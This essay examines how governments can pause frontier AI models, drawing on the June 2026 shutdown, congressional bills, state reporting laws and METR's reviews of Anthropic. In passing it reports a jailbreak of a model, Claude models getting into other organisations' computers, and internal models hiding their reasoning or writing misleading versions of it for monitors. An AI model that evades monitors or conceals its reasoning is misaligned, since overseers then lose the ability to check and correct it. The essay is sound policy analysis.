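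- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all three December commitments by naming a team, signing a contract and publishing a document. That is about as much as a company can do in a month, and it may be a useful start, since banks also rely on outside reviewers. But a company that ignores the accord's dates faces no set penalty and no restriction like Wells Fargo's asset cap.

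The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer its questions. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

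A subpoena cannot stop a model or require a repair. A case that follows from one might do either, but only at the end of an investigation, as when Everalbum and WW had to delete algorithms. The same power could give the accord a little force, since a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out may have deceived its customers, though the agency would have to prove that.

Of the American measures, only export controls have stopped a frontier model. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors of one bill wrote that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

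### State deadlines are for reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

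The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines are for telling the state what happened. A developer can report on time and leave the fault in place, as a company can under Connecticut's data breach rule. None of these duties lets a state official take a model offline.

A developer may not have to report an incident at all. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft. The state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 had caused no known harm, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it under either law. The federal government acted on the jailbreak within three days of the model's release, before a 15-day reporting limit would have run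 out.

State attorneys general can move faster under other laws. California gave xAI five days to answer its order in January, but that order concerned sexual images, which SB 53 does not address.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would give the government a direct power to stop a model. As of early December 2026 none of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most developed, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

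| Proposal | Power over a model | Who would test it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Government could block a dangerous model | Independent organisations | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | No release without approval | Independent organisations | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Commerce secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

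The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to keep a coalition together. It began as a long discussion draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. They introduced a shorter bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. That version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan's latest revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

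The threshold for intervention matters as much as the power to intervene. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under that test, a regulator would have struggled to justify the June shutdown on the evidence now public, since weaker models could reproduce what Amazon found.

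MONITOR would require approval before release, so any delay would burden the developer, and the government would not have to act first. But a regulator with too few testers could hold up harmless models for months, which is the reverse of the accord's weakness.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would cover models a company uses only internally, which Europe's recall power may not cover, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Of the proposals, this is the closest to a growth restriction on a bank, though regulators have no measure of a model's capability as well established as a bank's total assets.

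The draft's sponsors describe its emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the law in early 2027, routine testing would start in the second half of 2028, several model generations from now. Until then, officials could halt a model without having inspectors in place to judge a repair, much as in June. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

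Other proposals overlap with these. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Requiring developers to keep that ability is worthwhile whichever agency holds the power. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

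### A wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

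The wait would affect the company's research, so customers need not lose anything. It would give testers three to five times as long as the 18 days in June. But it is a proposal for legislation, and no agency can impose it now.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing the industry of bending regulation to its own advantage, here presumably by writing rules that large laboratories can afford and smaller rivals can't. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers gives the charge some support. After Politico published it in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The charge fits the November plan less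 well, because the wait applies only to the few companies that train the strongest models, including Anthropic.

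## Can a pause force more than a narrow fix?

The June shutdown got the government a set of promises and a classifier for one jailbreak. A longer pause under a purpose-built law, like the one Amodei proposes, might get more, but only if the developer has a deeper fix to offer and someone outside the company can recognise it.

### Bargaining power

A company loses money and customers every day its product is suspended, so it will probably agree to things it would resist in an ordinary investigation. Italy's dealings with OpenAI support this. The company answered the first demands on time but mishandled the campaign that was due after ChatGPT came back.

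The same pressure also favours quick fixes, because a developer losing revenue looks for the smallest change the regulator will accept. It can hire a supplier or train a classifier faster if it has to, but it can't finish a new pretraining run in three weeks, however much it spends. A pause therefore works best on repairs the company could already make but had put off or didn't think worthwhile. Anthropic considered the behaviour Amazon reported a borderline case and probably would not have hurried to fix it otherwise.

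A regulator can get more than a narrow fix by releasing the product in exchange for promises about work that takes longer. Such conditions can last. The order that capped Wells Fargo's assets bound the bank for eight years. Anthropic's June commitments also lasted beyond the pause, though their terms are secret.

Supporters of pauses also argue that a credible threat changes how companies behave before anyone issues an order. The best evidence is that, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's delay of its next model, Astra, is weaker evidence. The company slowed Astra's release in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributed the laboratories'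 change of mind to the Hugging Face intrusion. That accident seems to have mattered more than the June order, though OpenAI also knew by then what Commerce could do. Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

### What a company can show by the deadline

A company with a month to satisfy a regulator will work on what an official can see. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this pattern after studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and appointed officers to run them. Courts gradually accepted these as evidence of compliance, whether or not managers treated workers any differently. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later made a similar argument about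 privacy law, under which a company can point to its policies, audits and risk assessments while its products collect data much as before.

AI developers can easily do the same. They can readily announce a severity scale, a reporting channel and a round-the-clock team, but none of these alone makes a model harder to misuse. Numbers can also be misleading. AI startup founder Siméon Campos warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the labs could try to "game" any benchmarks the government used for regulation.

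Regulators' best safeguard against symbolic compliance is to test results instead of accepting paperwork, as the ICO did with cookie banners. They would have to test more than once, since Reuters found Grok still making sexualised pictures two weeks after X announced its limits. Edelman herself allowed that a symbolic office sometimes does eventually change a company, because its staff start pressing for the policy they administer. That takes years, though, so a company facing a deadline of a few weeks would only have time to set up the office.

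### Can outsiders tell a deep fix from a shallow one?

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report judging that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR reviewed that judgment in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

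If the risk is low because of what the models can't yet do, it may be higher with the next model. A regulator that cleared a model on this evidence would be relying on a temporary limitation rather than a repair.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples that the public could not see made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

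METR's researchers had much better access for their next piece of work, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In October, Anthropic gave them employee-level access to internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion.

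According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), even with better access, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check the reasoning behind them.

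Developers also miss faults in their own systems. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic also initially missed one of the incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it realised that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case because METR had asked for the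 files, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access even when there are few of them.

### Thirty days or 180

METR's past assessments give a rough idea of how long a check takes. For a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR (2026) took 29 days to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment window was one month, but the report came out in May, about three months after the work began.

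The table applies this record to a model under a pause. The 180-day entries are estimates that assume the company opens its systems.

| Question | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reported jailbreak still work? | Yes or no, with a failure rate | Also whether close variants work, and whether an update reopens the gap |
| How many harmless requests does the new safeguard block? | An estimate from an agreed set of requests | The rate in real use, if the model is back on sale |
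| Does the company's written safety argument hold together? | Usually | Also whether internal records support it |
| Have models misbehaved inside the company? | Mostly what the company reports | Much more, from searching logs and questioning staff |
| Does the model hide its aims or abilities? | No reliable answer | Some evidence, but no proof |

The first two rows are roughly what CAISI could have covered in June. A regulator would most want an answer on the last row, but that answer is getting harder to find. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may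 notice more often that they are being tested.

The developer may replace the model before a six-month check ends, so the check should also cover how the company trains and monitors all its models.

Some critics doubt that METR is the right body for this. In September Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff.

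METR's published verdicts don't seem to favour the companies it evaluates, but Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank examiner. A bank can't send its examiners away or choose which of their findings the government sees. A regulator could close part of this gap by lifting a pause only if outside evaluators get access and officials receive their unredacted findings.

### Use inside the company

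A halt to public release still lets the developer keep using the model. In the same August report, Anthropic ranked its own use of its models above customers' use as a likely source of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its staff give the models access that customers don't have to code, computing power and the training of later models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model, Model 2, that performed noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. Anthropic used both models "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. It said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trained without intending to release.

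More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills in November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another debate was over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their accounts.

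OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson largely accepted the objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Defenders of pauses can answer that an order could also cover a company's internal use of a model. The June order restricted some internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, although American staff could carry on. A better order could forbid particular internal uses, such as letting the paused model write code for its successor, but it would still have to let engineers use the model to test the repair. Outside officials can also see at once whether a chatbot is offline, but not what several thousand employees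 are doing with it. Without inspectors or access to logs, regulators would have to trust the company to comply with a ban on internal use.

A regulator that only blocks releases gives companies a reason to keep their best models private. The public would then be safer from misuse by outsiders, but would know less about what the models can do.

### What users lose, and where they go

Users who lose one model can often switch to another. Within hours of the Defense Department ending its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In June, Anthropic's customers could move to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor, and according to Anthropic, an attacker could do the same.

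There is a good argument against pausing one model for a fault that all its rivals share, because users can switch to a rival with the same fault. If only the paused model has the fault, the regulator wants users to switch, and losing customers gives the developer a reason to hurry. Officials therefore have to test rival models before ordering a pause, to learn which case they are dealing with.

The harm to users is harder to measure. The best evidence comes from Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how much activity in Italy changed between the four working days before the block and the four after it, relative to Austria, France and Spain. This comparison should remove the effect of anything common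 to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

The block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output. On an average day about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the estimate for Italy was 0.6 percentage points higher after the block, well within the range of chance. Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs or tasks). The share of users closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the 1.4% average. Less experienced programmers, meaning those with newer accounts, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. The researchers suspect that novices had been accepting faulty code without recognising the faults, though ChatGPT may also have distracted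 them.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more alarming effect. It found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. That figure measures only new software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not fall, and users without an affiliation showed no effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this version with the larger study in 2024, so the 50% figure is a bad guide to how much a pause disrupts work.

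Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches for VPNs jumped in the following days, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, and noted that many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

None of this applies neatly to June 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and other assistants, including GitHub Copilot, stayed available. Programmers now hand over whole tasks to AI, so losing a leading model probably disrupts their work more. VPNs couldn't restore access in June because Anthropic had withdrawn the models everywhere. But its customers still had Opus 4.8, a fairly strong substitute. The disruption was probably uneven, with most people barely affected and a few, like Legion LegalTech, describing the loss as a threat to their business.

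### Orders at an official's discretion

Officials who can stop a product within hours can also use that power against a company they dislike. Just Security called the breadth of the June order unprecedented and contrasted it with Commerce's May 2025 announcement that it would rescind the previous administration's AI export rule because the rule would have stifled innovation. It also noted that without broader safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off directives to use. Investors complained more about the uncertainty than about the principle. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

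No legislature can list every dangerous fault in advance, which is the usual argument for giving regulators discretion in urgent cases. It justifies a quick order, but not secret reasons or the lack of an appeal. Under American banking law, the FDIC can issue temporary orders quickly, and a bank can challenge them in court. A similar rule for AI would not remove political motives, but officials would have to defend their evidence before a judge while the product was still suspended.

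### Where the two sides really differ

People disagree about whether a deep repair exists. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said in September that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026). If Marks is right, a regulator can't order a company to fix misalignment by a date, any more than it could order a cure for a disease. It can hold a model back until somebody finds a method, but that is an open-ended ban and needs a different justification from a remediation deadline. People who think the problem is mostly neglected engineering expect far more from a pause.

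They also differ over who should have the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive, as METR's was. Nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe, so requiring developers to do so could keep all of them off the market. Requiring the regulator to prove danger would let most models return quickly, including some whose faults the tests missed. Bank supervisors put the burden on the bank, but they have a much clearer idea of what a sound bank looks like.

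A narrow fix that stops a known attack has some value, and in June it took less than three weeks. But a government that lifts a pause also vouches for the product, and customers may assume the approval covers more than officials tested. How much that matters depends on whether anyone keeps testing afterwards.

People who fear criminals and foreign spies have good reason to want a dangerous model off the public market, and a better classifier may address most of their concern. Others worry about what models do on their own, and they point to cases like Hugging Face, where the developer had not released the agents, so there was no public release to stop.
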